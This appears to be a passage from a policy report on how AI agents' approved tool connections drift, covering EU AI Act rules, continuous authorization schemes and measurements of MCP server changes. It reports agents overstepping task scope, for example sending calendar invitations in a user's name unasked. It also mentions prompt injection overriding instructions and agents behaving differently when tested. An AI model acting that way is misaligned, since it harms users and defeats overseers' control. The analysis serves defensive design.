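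Many AI agents fall outside the high-risk class and need no conformity assessment, so there is no assessed purpose or set of planned changes to compare them with. The main question under Article 25 is whether an agent's purpose has become high-risk. A company could connect a general-purpose assistant to its email, files and payment system without triggering an assessment under the Act, as long as this didn't give the assistant a high-risk purpose. The company could still write its own declaration and hold its staff to it, but the Act's rules on substantial modification don't require this.

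### Tool inventories and model reports

Nannini and colleagues start from what an agent does rather than how its developers describe it. They argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. A provider's basic task is therefore to list all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This is close to the list a security reviewer would want of what the agent can reach, but it also includes the people affected.

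The inventory is part of a twelve-step procedure for complying with the AI Act and other EU laws that apply to agents, such as those on data protection and product security. Nannini and colleagues also propose versioned snapshots of the tool catalogue, so that a provider can tell which tools an agent had at a given time. The provider of a recruitment agent could then show that its assessment covered a calendar tool and that somebody added a social media search tool in March. The snapshots wouldn't determine whether the addition was a substantial modification, but without them the provider might not know that it needed to consider the question.

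They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. They also identify a need for controls outside the language model that minimise an agent's privileges. An instruction not to email outsiders is weak protection if a stranger's message can override it, but a mail server that rejects outside addresses will enforce the limit whatever the model does.

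The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) contains separate commitments for companies that make the most capable models. Signatories must send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. They must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, and the code lists access to additional tools as one example of a change that could do so.

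This commitment would rarely help with integration drift at an ordinary company. It falls on the model's maker, who may reasonably have assumed from the start that customers would connect email and file storage. If one customer adds both to a support assistant, the model's maker probably won't know, and its explanation of the model's overall risks may be as sound as before.

### Limits that an operator cannot waive

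A provider that writes its own declaration can make it as loose as an assessor will accept. Under proposals for fixed limits, someone other than the provider would decide what an AI system may never do. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, proposed a licensing system of this kind in *A Narrow Path* (2024).

ControlAI proposes licensing both AI models and the applications built on them. The regulator would automatically approve an application that involved no significant capability upgrade, and would examine the others. Developers would have to provide safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The aim is to allow only bounded AI, whose developers can show in advance what it will be unable to do. Some kinds of access to outside systems would be illegal even if the operator had authorised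 them.

A ban that operators cannot waive makes most sense where people other than the operator bear the harm. If the support assistant sends a customer's details to a stranger, the customer suffers for the company's decision. The company's consent to the email tool is also a weak safeguard if an administrator gave it in a hurry, perhaps while reconnecting an app that had stopped working. An attacker who took over an administrator's account could consent to anything the administrator could.

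Fixed limits would also keep the evidence for an approval valid for longer. Suppose a safety case shows that an assistant can't leak private files because it has no way to send anything outside the company. That argument fails as soon as somebody connects a tool that can. If the law and the software both prevented the operator from connecting one, a regulator could keep relying on the safety case while the operator changed other things.

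A regulator could use Willison's three properties to set such a limit by prohibiting any assistant from combining private data, untrusted text and an outward channel, whatever its operator wanted. This would stop the support assistant from having both email and the shared drive. It would also prohibit many useful products, including any assistant that reads a person's inbox and answers messages unsupervised. The regulator could make an exception if a person approved each message, but it would then have to decide how carefully that person must read them.

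ControlAI's automatic approvals are harder to apply to connections, because it is unclear when a newly connected tool amounts to a capability upgrade. A regulator could interpret the phrase in several ways:

- If it refers to what the model can do, as measured by standard tests, none of the five changes to the support assistant would count, since the model stays the same.
- If it refers to the kinds of action the whole system can take, the email tool would count, but the shared drive might not, because the assistant could already read documents.
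- If it includes everything the system can reach, the email tool and the shared drive would both count, and so would the broader key if it exposed customer accounts to the assistant.

The narrowest reading could let a company get automatic approval for the combination most dangerous to its customers, while the broadest might require the regulator to examine an application whenever an office connected a new folder. ControlAI designed its plan mainly to prevent the development of superintelligence, and a test based on the model's abilities may be adequate for that. A regulator who wanted to apply the plan to everyday agents would need a separate definition for changes in the tools and data an agent can reach.

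*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes limiting how independently an agent may act. It defines levels of autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only monitor it and stop it in an emergency. An outside body would issue an autonomy certificate setting the highest level at which a particular agent could work in a particular environment. The developer would need to renew the certificate if that environment changed.

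"Environment" describes a new connection better than "capability upgrade" does. The shared drive changes the assistant's surroundings without making it more skilled or more independent. A certificate could also allow the email tool on condition that a staff member approved every message. The certifier would still have to define how much change requires renewal. The certificate would need renewing every day if each new document counted, but limiting renewal to major changes would require someone to judge which changes were major.

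### Verdict on the five changes

The support assistant is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. Under Nannini and colleagues' classification, a customer-service agent that answers queries, creates tickets and even processes refunds becomes high-risk if a company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. None of the five changes does this, so none would require a conformity assessment. If the company were a lender and later used the assistant to assess borrowers' creditworthiness, that new purpose would make it the provider of a high-risk system.

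The email tool could still trigger another duty. Under Article 50, providers must generally ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. As approved, the assistant only files tickets, and staff reply to customers. If it began to answer customers by email, customers would probably have to be told that the replies came from an AI system.

To compare the two approaches, suppose that the assistant is high-risk and that its provider declared only the original connections. For the verdicts under fixed limits, also suppose a licence based on capability upgrades and an autonomy certificate that covers the assistant's tools and data.

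| Change | Substantial modification, if the assistant were high-risk? | New review under fixed limits? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Reworded description | Only if the wording alters the tickets enough to affect compliance | Probably not |
| B. Moved server | Probably not, unless the new host weakens security | Probably not, unless the certificate specifies the host |
| C. Broader key | Possibly, because of its effect on security | Unclear for the licence; probably yes for the certificate |
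| D. Email tool | Probably, because it creates a new route for attack | Probably yes, and a fixed limit might forbid it |
| E. Shared drive | Possibly, depending on the documents and whether the assistant has email | Unclear for the licence; yes for the certificate |

The assistant's stated purpose, handling support requests, stays the same in all five changes, so a declaration that covered only purpose would allow them all. The verdicts depend on what the provider declared about connections and on whether the changes affect compliance in other ways. If the provider had planned for the email tool and tested it properly, change D would not be a substantial modification, though a fixed limit could still prohibit it.

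A declaration still works only if somebody notices the change, through pinning for change A or by checking the new key's scope for change C. If the provider had declared that the ticket server's key may only create tickets, it would be clear that the administrator should not have installed the new key in change C without a review.

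## The view that permissions should be recalculated continuously

On a fourth view, software recalculates what a system may do whenever the evidence behind its permissions changes. On the strict, significance-based and purpose-based views, someone instead decides whether a change should send the system back to reviewers. With continuous recalculation, the support assistant would have separate permissions rather than a single approval. It might lose permission to file tickets in the morning and regain it by the afternoon, while keeping permission to read customers' messages.

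Supporters point out that circumstances change much more often than reviewers meet. Shajari (2026) argues in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* that an agent's permissions can stop being appropriate even if nobody changes the agent. An outside service it relies on may start to fail, a security control may break, or its owner may become less willing to accept risk. A rule that responds only to configuration changes would miss all of these.

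The agent's task can also change. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that goes from editing and testing code to publishing it. Its model and tools stay the same, but its mistakes now affect other people. A user who gives the agent broad permission at the start also gives it to every later version. If the permission is narrow and fixed, the agent eventually can't finish its work, or it asks for confirmation so often that people stop reading the requests.

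Shajari adds that organisations often trust employees with more access than a task needs, because supervision, professional judgement and the risk of losing their jobs restrain them. Software agents have no job to lose, so their permissions have to do more to restrain them.

### A ceiling and the authority beneath it

In Shajari's proposal, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), the person or organisation responsible for authorising an agent (the principal) declares a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. At any moment, the agent has only the part of that authority that current evidence justifies, called its effective authority.

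The software calculates this authority in several steps:

1. It collects evidence about the agent, such as test results, security checks and monitoring reports.
2. It keeps only evidence that is both valid and applicable. A test report is valid if it is genuine and hasn't expired. It is applicable if the conditions under which the test took place still hold.
3. It works out which claims the remaining evidence supports, for example that the agent trades safely without supervision.
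4. It applies the principal's policy, which states how much authority those claims justify, and removes anything above the ceiling.

Some policy rules can also depend directly on current conditions, without any change in the evidence. In Shajari's notation, effective authority is

*A*<sub>eff</sub> = *F*(*A*, *X*, *E*\*, *C*, *P*),

where *A* is the ceiling, *X* the current state of the system and its surroundings, *E*\* the usable evidence, *C* the supported claims and *P* the policy.

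The second step allows an agent's authority to shrink even when the agent hasn't changed. Suppose a company tests a trading agent in calm markets, and prices then become very volatile. The test report is still genuine, but it no longer describes the conditions in which the agent is trading.

Authority here is a list of limits rather than a score, covering permitted actions, resources, spending limits, degree of independence, rights to delegate, required human approvals and several other matters. Shajari compares such lists using a partial order. List *A* is contained in list *B*, written *A* ⪯ *B*, if *A* is no more permissive than *B* in any respect, so *B* allows every request that *A* allows. Effective authority must always satisfy *A*<sub>eff</sub> ⪯ *A*.

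The order is only partial because some sets can't be ranked. Consider three versions of the support assistant:

- *P* can only file tickets.
- *Q* can file tickets and email customers.
- *R* can file tickets and read the shared drive.

*Q* and *R* both contain *P*, but neither contains the other. A change from *Q* to *R* removes one power and adds another, so a reviewer can't dismiss it as a reduction. A single trust score could hide this change if it were the same for both versions.

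A set of permissions can fall within a ceiling and still be unsafe. A ceiling that contains both *Q* and *R* also allows the assistant to email private documents from the drive, which neither version could do. Shajari's limits can refer to each other, so a principal could prohibit that combination, but someone would have to think of it when setting the ceiling or the policy.

### Relevant changes and changes that alter authority

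Recalculating everything after every event would be wasteful, so ACCA sorts changes by their effects. A change is authorisation-relevant if it could affect the evidence, a supported claim, a policy condition or the approval of a particular action. It is authority-material if recalculation changes the set of permissions.

In Shajari's trading example, changing a dashboard's colour theme is neither relevant nor authority-material, because no evidence depends on it. Replacing the agent's model is relevant, since earlier tests may not apply to the new model. It is also authority-material if the agent loses permissions as a result. Some changes fall in between, affecting one action but not the agent's general permissions. For example, an agent may be allowed to place orders of up to $10,000, and a compliance check may have cleared one order for $8,000. If somebody withdraws that clearance, the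 order can't go ahead, but the $10,000 limit remains.

The size of a change doesn't determine its category. For example, a stock-market crash is irrelevant to an agent whose permissions don't depend on market conditions. A small edit to a settings file, however, may remove the only evidence for an important permission.

### An order approved under version 41

Agents often get approval for an action some time before it takes effect. ACCA therefore numbers each version of an agent's authority and attaches the current number, which Shajari calls an epoch, to every approved action.

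Suppose a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order enters a queue. Before the queue program submits it, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit, and the software issues version 42. If the queue program treated the order as already approved, it would carry out a decision based on authority the agent no longer had. Under ACCA, a checkpoint in front of the broker compares the two version numbers and rejects the order because they differ. The agent can ask again, but the order must pass a complete check under version 42.

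The policy in this example gave a smaller limit because the evidence had changed, not because anyone had edited it. A system that cancelled approvals only after policy edits could therefore have let the order through. The version number shows only that authority changed, so version 42 could equally have been broader than version 41.

The method also rejects some harmless actions. Shajari's software keeps one version number for all of an agent's permissions, so a change to any of them invalidates every waiting action. Even an order well within the new limit would need approval again. But when somebody withdraws clearance for a single order, the number stays the same, so the order is not invalidated. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases but has not built it.

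### Six trading scenarios

Shajari built a prototype on AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading program, and ran 48 tests in that domain. They cover six scenarios.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to trade options, then a kind of derivative its ceiling doesn't list | The software refused both |
| A less-tested model replaces the original | The agent's authority shrank |
| The market leaves the tested conditions, then returns to them | The order limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and the agent lost live trading; it regained both when the market returned |
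| Two policies respond to the same loss of evidence | One allowed orders up to $1,000 and no live trading; the other allowed $5,000 and live trading |
| Somebody changes the dashboard theme | Nothing changed, and an earlier approval still worked |
| The agent presents an approval from version 1 after version 2 takes effect | The software refused it before contacting the broker |

The last test is a simpler version of the queued-order case. The prototype used a simulated broker and presented the old approval directly to the checkpoint, without a queue.

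The two policies started from the same facts, yet one allowed orders five times as large and kept live trading. ACCA doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, so a person has to decide that in advance and write it into the policy.

The tests show that the software follows its rules in these cases, but not that it would notice changes in a working business, because Shajari supplied each change to the software directly. Shajari also designed the framework, the prototype and the scenarios, and has applied for two Canadian patents on related techniques. Shajari hasn't compared ACCA with another continuous system. None of the scenarios involves connecting a new tool or data source, so the evidence on integration drift is indirect.

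Computing time is unlikely to be the main burden. Recalculating authority took about 3.6 millionths of a second on a laptop-class processor, compared with 1.0 for a change that affected nothing. Shajari measured this with a security-operations configuration instead of the trading one, and excluded the time needed to collect evidence or contact other systems. Retesting an agent could take hours or days.

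### Evidence that cannot raise the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang propose a similar design with a stricter separation between evidence and the ceiling. Their rule for an agent's active authority at time *t* is

*P*<sub>t</sub> = *P*<sub>t</sub><sup>prop</sup> ∩ *B*,

where *P*<sub>t</sub><sup>prop</sup> is the authority the software proposes and *B* is the ceiling. The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what appears in both. The software can reduce authority freely but needs specified evidence to expand it, and only a new grant from the user can replace *B*.

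Supporters of continuous recalculation are wary of letting agents earn wider permissions through good performance, because the agent often produces the evidence itself. A coding agent's record of passed tests, for example, comes from the same sessions in which it would benefit from wider permissions. Such a record may justify granting the agent more of the permissions its ceiling allows, but it doesn't show that the agent can resist malicious instructions.

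They add a second safeguard, a list of the kinds of change that leave a grant in force. If anything else changes, the software suspends the grant, even if everything the agent tries to do is below the ceiling. For instance, a user might accept new entries in an agent's memory but not a new model provider. A change of provider would then suspend the grant, whereas ACCA would recalculate the agent's authority and might leave it unchanged.

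Zhang and Zhang prove that, under four conditions, no change to an agent can take its effects beyond the ceilings users have set. The conditions are that every protected action passes through the monitor, no action does more than the monitor checked, any authority passed to another agent also stays below a user's ceiling, and the agent can't alter the monitor. The proof doesn't cover information that flows between two permitted actions, such as reading a drive and sending an email. Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often permissions go stale or how often their rules would interrupt useful work.

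### Certificates that an authority can suspend

In ACCA, an organisation's own software maintains the permissions. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that deployments carry a certificate that regulators and insurers can check and an outside authority can withdraw.

Saparning defines a deployment as the model, its data, the actions it can take, the role of human supervisors, its technical controls and its intended use. An assessment gives the deployment five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, control, and auditability. By default, every score in a high-risk field must reach the threshold for that field and jurisdiction, so high accuracy can't make up for an unreliable shutdown mechanism. The digitally signed certificate states the approved scope, any conditions and an expiry date.

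The authority could suspend or revoke a certificate if a serious incident occurred, the evidence proved inaccurate, regulators changed the thresholds, or the system changed beyond its approved scope. Suspension would be automatic if an update or incident pushed a score below its threshold.

Because the definition includes actions and data, connecting an email tool or a shared drive changes the deployment even if the model stays the same. Whether the certificate remains valid depends on how broadly the authority wrote its scope. Suspending a certificate is also cruder than recalculating permissions, because the whole support assistant would have to stop, whereas ACCA could withdraw email access and let it keep filing tickets. The advantage of a certificate is that outsiders can check it without relying on the operator's software.

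Someone still has to tell the authority about a new connection. Saparning would fingerprint the evidence behind each certificate, which would reveal later tampering with that evidence but not a newly connected drive. Saparning expects insurers to enforce the scheme by refusing to cover uncertified systems. Operators would then have a strong reason to get a certificate, but also a reason not to report changes that might make them lose it. The proposal is conceptual, and Saparning reports no trial.

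### Limits that only the agent is expected to respect

These designs all assume that something outside the agent can stop it. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* tested what agents do when nothing stops them. The researchers gave 13 language models 648 tasks in areas such as cloud computing, finance and office work, and recorded 25,207 attempts. Each task was meant to have an acceptable way to complete it, along with tempting extra steps that went too far. The tools for those steps worked if the agent called them.

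The researchers counted four kinds of drift:

- Data drift means reading information the task doesn't call for.
- Tool drift means using tools beyond their permitted purpose.
- Scope drift means affecting people or systems outside the request.
- Time drift means continuing to act, or keeping information, after the task should have ended.

In one task, a user asked an agent to create a poll for scheduling a meeting, close it after four votes, and report the winning time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in one attempt, but also sent calendar invitations in the user's name and saved a summary. The polling service had returned a note recommending an invitation, but nobody had told the agent to send one. The agent's final message listed the invitations among the completed work.

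The models that completed the most tasks generally drifted more. The table gives results for five of the 13, using the simplest set-up.

| Model | Completed the task | Drifted | Completed without drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
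| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Llama-4-Maverick's drift rate was low mostly because it got little done. Ministral-3-14B had the highest rate of clean completion, although several models finished more tasks.

Most tasks could be completed without drift. At least one of eight models succeeded without it at least once on 86% of the tasks analysed, and every success involved drift on only 35 tasks (5%). Drift also tended to recur on the same tasks. When one of the three most drift-prone models overstepped on a task, it did so in about 83–86% of its attempts at that task.

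Data drift was the most common kind of drift for nearly every model, and it tended to happen early, while agents were gathering background. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to plan first and then carry out its plan, its drift fell from 60.5% to 7.7%, but its completion rate also fell, from 92.5% to 24.4%.

The drift rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary offices, because the researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents to drift. Their automatic check accepted a task only if an agent drifted in at least two of eight trial attempts, though people could also admit tasks that failed the check. Most of the boundaries came from professional norms not stated in the instructions, so an agent could drift without disobeying anything it had been told. One person audited 20 tasks and found that the acceptable route was faulty in six, so some of the drift may reflect badly designed tasks.

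The experiment is still good evidence against relying on an agent to infer where its permissions end. With access to both email and the drive, the support assistant might attach a private document to a reply to be helpful, even with no attacker involved. So when ACCA withdraws a permission, software outside the model has to refuse calls that require it. Even that software would miss some of the drift in the experiment. An agent may have general permission to read customer records but no good reason to read them for a particular email, and the software could catch this only if it had information about the task.

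### Missing dependencies

ACCA recalculates a permission only if its records link that permission to whatever changed. Suppose the company recorded that its tests of the ticket tool depended on the model and the server's address, but left out the tool's description. When the vendor rewords the description in change A, the assistant keeps its permission based on tests that no longer apply to the tool.

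Shajari acknowledges that the prototype worked with dependencies its designer already knew about, and that a version number can't reveal a change nobody has observed. Fingerprints of tool definitions could reveal change A, but not a change to the program behind the tool. No general procedure can find every way access might spread, though people can examine a small, fixed system.

One reply is that ACCA refuses any consequential action the ceiling doesn't list, so a forgotten dependency can't by itself give an agent a new kind of power. A cautious company could also treat every unfamiliar change as relevant. This would be close to the strict rule, but software would make the first assessment and the assistant could keep whatever permissions the remaining evidence supports.

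Software can quickly establish that old evidence no longer applies, but restoring a permission still requires new evidence. If the company has an automated test for the ticket tool, the assistant might regain its permission within minutes. If a person has to examine a new hosting company, the review takes as long as it would under any other rule. Continuous recalculation mainly changes what the assistant may do until the new evidence is ready.

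Attackers can also use automatic reductions to cause disruption. A stranger could send messages to the support address that are designed to set off a monitor, so that the assistant keeps losing permissions. Shajari suggests asking for corroboration when the evidence is ambiguous and acting at once only on clear failures, such as a failed cryptographic check, but has not tested this against attackers.

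### The last chance to refuse an action

A recalculated permission protects people only if software checks it before the action takes effect. The company's own database could compare version numbers and save a ticket in a single operation, leaving no gap between the two steps. An outside mail service can't check the company's version numbers. A checkpoint can compare them just before handing over an email, but the assistant's authority might change before the service accepts the email, and nobody can reliably recall it after that.

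This gap is a minor problem for integration drift because it may last less than a second, while an outdated approval can last for months. Routes around the checkpoint matter more, such as a browser that can open the same files as a blocked Google Drive tool.

ACCA lets a policy take weak checks into account. The company could allow the assistant to file tickets by itself but require a staff member to approve each email to an outside address. For this to work, the company has to know which routes its checks cover. Shajari warns that a connector could report more protection than it provides, and the prototype could not verify such reports.

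### Who sets the ceiling

Neither ACCA nor Zhang and Zhang's design sets the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang note that a high ceiling gives little protection, while a low one interrupts useful work. A company that wanted to avoid interruptions could set the ceiling high enough on the first day to include email, shared drives and customer accounts. EU law gives providers a similar reason to declare planned changes broadly.

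Raising the ceiling therefore needs a separate review. The reviewer should consider everything the higher ceiling would allow, including combinations of tools and data, even if the agent won't use them all at once. If an administrator could raise the ceiling from a settings page to fix a blocked tool, recalculating permissions below it would offer little protection.

Defenders can reply that most changes don't affect the ceiling, so reviewers can concentrate on the few that do. A high ceiling is also less dangerous than a broad declaration if each permission stays inactive until evidence supports it. A company might set a ceiling that includes email but let the assistant write only drafts until it had passed tests with real customer messages. That protection depends on the tests, and an agent that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in each. Shajari's model doesn't yet account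 for this.

### Verdict on the five changes

Suppose the ceiling covers only what the support assistant's reviewers originally approved. Suppose also that the company has linked its evidence to the ticket tool's description, host and key, and that a checkpoint examines every tool call.

| Change | Result of the recalculation | What people would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| A. Reworded description | Earlier tests may no longer apply, so the assistant might only draft tickets for staff to file | Repeat the tests |
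| B. Moved server | Evidence about the old host no longer applies, so the assistant might have to stop sending tickets | Check the new host |
| C. Broader key | The assistant may still only create tickets, but the key allows more than the ceiling does | Install a narrower key, or review a higher ceiling |
| D. Email tool | The checkpoint refuses to send email | Review a higher ceiling |
| E. Shared drive | The checkpoint refuses to read the drive | Review a higher ceiling |

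Changes A and B are relevant, but they alter the assistant's authority only if the policy makes permission to file tickets depend on the lapsed evidence. If new tests gave the same results, the assistant would regain its original permissions without anyone reopening the whole approval.

For change C, the calculation gives the right answer but the checkpoint can't enforce it. The vendor's server holds the key, so it could read customer accounts while only an ordinary request to create a ticket passed through the checkpoint. This breaks Zhang and Zhang's condition that no action does more than the monitor has checked. The service that stores the accounts has to enforce the limit instead, so the company has to replace the key.

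The verdicts on D and E depend on the low ceiling. If the principal had allowed for both connections from the start, the software could activate each one as soon as it passed its own tests. The assistant would then have both, unless somebody had written a rule against using the two together.

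## How often approved connections change, and what harm has followed

The four views differ partly over facts. The choice between them depends on how often approved connections change, how visible the changes are, how often they cause harm, and whether reviewers have time to keep up. No rule works if nobody notices a change. A company could review every change if vendors rarely changed their tools, but if vendors change them constantly and almost always harmlessly, the company would do better to review only the changes that matter, provided it can recognise them.

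Three studies from 2026 measured how vendors change MCP servers, as in changes A and B to the support assistant. They did not measure changes that companies make to their own systems, such as the new key, the email tool and the shared drive. Stein's study of 177,000 public tools gives some idea of which tools people install, but not of how often they add them to systems that reviewers have already approved. The evidence on harm is thinner and comes mostly from individual incidents.

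### Changes in the official registry

The official MCP registry is a public list of servers to which anyone can add an entry. Each entry gives the server's name, a short description, the software packages that contain it and the web address of any hosted version. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the entire registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025.

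Only the 8,900 servers with more than one published version could show a change. Kraishan compared each version with the next, looking at the description, the packages and the addresses of hosted versions. Of these servers, 51.1% had changed at least one of the three. About 21% had added a package or address, and 16% had withdrawn one. Silent changes, in which a server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed, had occurred in 40.6%.

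Most silent changes are less alarming than the term suggests. Rewritten descriptions, which affected 36.4% of the servers, all count as silent. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) points out that the registry limits a description to 100 characters. This text is separate from the tool descriptions that a model reads, so a publisher who rewrites it may only be advertising the same server differently.

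Moves to a new host matter more for security. Kraishan found that 370 servers (4.2%) had moved a hosted version to a different host while keeping the same registry name, as in change B. An application that looks up the address by name could start sending data to the new host without warning its users. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the application can distinguish a migration from a takeover. A few publishers release new versions very often, including one that had released 1,159 versions of a server, but the figure barely changed when Kraishan limited each server to 20 comparisons.

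None of the 72,606 records includes a tool definition, because the registry doesn't store them. If the vendor of the ticket tool rewords its description, as in change A, the registry entry can stay the same. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and treat a move to a new host as a change that needs users' consent.

Among the servers that changed, the median first change came on the day of publication. Kraishan concludes that a review at installation typically describes a server that has already changed, but that holds only for people who install a server on its first day. If a publisher corrects a typo an hour after posting an entry, a company that connects the server a month later reviews the corrected version.

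### Three months of registry entries

Bharti followed the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026, using 120 saved copies. The copies covered 19,099 servers in total, and the number of active entries grew from 3,510 to 18,966 over the period. For each server in each copy, Bharti calculated one fingerprint of the whole entry and another of the description alone.

Over 30 days, entries changed for 11.9% of the servers listed at the start, and descriptions changed for 3.3%. The first figure includes routine version updates and was fairly stable, at 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3% in three separate 30-day periods. Entries never changed for three-quarters of the servers that Bharti could follow for long enough.

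New servers changed most often. The 5,594 servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks after they first appeared had 20.2 changes per 1,000 servers per day in the first week and 6.9 in the tenth. A company can therefore expect fewer changes to a server's entry if it connects an established server rather than one in its first week.

Some evidence suggests that servers gain tools more often than they lose them. In Bharti's data, 861 servers had descriptions that included a tool count. Publishers raised the count 248 times and lowered it 17 times, and one raised it from 8 to 27 in a single day. Bharti did not check these counts against the tools themselves.

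### The compounding error

On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. It is tempting to work out from this how many would change in a month. If each server had the same chance of changing every day, the share that had changed at least once after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)<sup>30</sup> ≈ 35.8%.

The measured share was only a third as large, and the gap widened over longer periods.

| Period | Predicted by compounding | Measured |
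|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| 60 days | 58.7% | 16.3% |
| 89 days | 73.1% | 19.1% |

The calculation is wrong because it assumes that a new random set of servers changes each day. Suppose a registry has 100 servers, and the same one changes every day while the other 99 never do. The daily rate is 1%, and compounding it over 30 days gives an estimate that 26% of the servers have changed, when only 1% have.

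The real registry is less extreme but has the same pattern. Among 18,748 servers, Bharti counted 15,805 changes, all from 4,652 servers. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of the changes. A company that relied on compounding would expect half of its records of these entries to be out of date after about 47 days, but most would still be accurate after 89 days. The 89-day figure is the least certain, because Bharti could calculate it only for servers listed early in the study.

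### Why checking the busiest servers misses most rewrites

If 5% of servers make most of the changes, rechecking only those servers seems sensible. Bharti tested this policy on past data by ranking servers according to their changes in the first 44 or 60 days, then counting how many of the servers that changed later were in the top 5%.

The policy caught 26–29% of the listed servers whose entries later changed in any way, but only 19–22% of those whose descriptions were rewritten. The second figure drops to about 10% when it also counts servers that joined the registry after the ranking, which the policy could not include.

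Past rewrites help to predict later ones. In one comparison, 13.8% of servers that had rewritten their descriptions in the first half of the study did so again in the second, against 2.8% of the others. But only about 5% of servers had an earlier rewrite. Among 1,000 servers, these rates would produce about 7 rewrites from the 50 servers with a history and 27 from the 950 without one. Checking all 50 would therefore catch about a fifth of the rewrites, and any further checks would have to be made on servers with no history to rank them by.

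New servers are less of a problem for a company with a fixed list of approved servers than for someone auditing the whole registry. But the company would still miss most rewrites if it watched only the servers that had changed before. Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as its fingerprint changes, which is the same method as pinning, and also checking the whole list periodically. Across the registry, fingerprints changed about 39 times a day.

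Bharti also examined an automated scanner that had issued verdicts on 18,543 registry descriptions. Of these, 747 (4%) referred to text that the publisher had since replaced. Only 13 of the 747 had expired, so expiry dates alone would have left almost all the outdated verdicts in force. About half of the 747 were already out of date when issued, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. A company's reviewers could make the same mistake if they worked from last month's list of connections. The scanner was Bharti's own, and others may be better or worse.

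### Changes to the tools themselves

Registry entries show little about what a model can do with a server. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the tools themselves. From npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, they collected 515 servers that they could still run, along with 9,273 past and current versions. Comparing each server's first version with its latest, they found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%, a total of 54.6%.

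The most common changes were reworded tool descriptions and new tools. On average, servers gained tools and inputs, and their descriptions grew longer. This growth agrees with Bharti's finding on stated tool counts and suggests that the typical update adds to what a model can call.

Hosted servers were also unreliable. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 of them every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Many companies may therefore first notice a change when a tool stops working. The failure prompts someone to investigate, but also gives them a reason to connect a replacement in a hurry.

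### How updates affect an agent's work

Liu and colleagues then tested whether such changes make agents worse at their tasks. They chose 123 servers and used a language model to write 201 tasks, each requiring several tools. Another model, acting as the servers' developers, made one kind of change to a server's code in each round, such as adding a tool or rewording a description. It was told to keep the existing functions working. Twelve language models attempted the tasks with the original servers and again after three and five rounds of changes. The model that wrote the tasks also scored how fully each was completed, from 1 to 10.

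| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The weakest models lost little because they did badly from the start. Among the stronger ones, Claude Opus 4.6 lost much less than two models that had started with almost the same score, so the effect of an update depends partly on which model uses the tool.

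In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, it searched for all trains between the two cities and got a perfect score. After the description of one input was changed to mention that another tool could supply station codes, the agent looked up codes first, searched only between two particular stations, and scored 5. The ticket tool could still do everything it had done before. A reviewer would need to look for this kind of effect in change A, and reading the new description might not reveal it.

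Adding a tool lowered scores by about 0.96 points on average, rewording a tool's description by 0.81, and removing a tool by only 0.13. These figures are rough because Liu and colleagues divided the effect equally when several kinds of change had affected the same task. They still suggest that a company should repeat some of its tests after a vendor adds a tool, even if the assistant doesn't need it.

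The study's design may partly explain the overall decline, because Liu and colleagues kept only tasks that seemed solvable with the original tools, which gave those tools an advantage. In a second experiment, they tested three models on 50 older versions of real servers, and GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower with the old versions than with the current ones. Vendors had moved from the old versions to the current ones, so the agents did better after the real updates, yet Liu and colleagues take the result as confirmation that real changes cause the same problem. More likely, the tasks suited the tools they were written for, and agents do somewhat worse with any other version.

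Either way, test results with one set of tools may not hold for another. The benchmark left out servers that require an API key. Liu and colleagues say these servers usually change more often. It also measured only how well agents completed their tasks, so a lower score could reflect a task failure, such as a missed train, but not a leaked document.

### Why the figures differ

The three studies give figures from 3% to 55% because they counted different things.

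| Source | What they compared | Over what period | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Registry entries of servers with several versions | All published versions, up to 11 months | 51.1% of servers |
| Bharti | Whole registry entries | 30 days | 11.9% of servers |
| Bharti | Registry descriptions only | 30 days | 3.3% of servers |
| Liu and colleagues | Tools in working npm packages | First version to latest | 54.6% of original tools |

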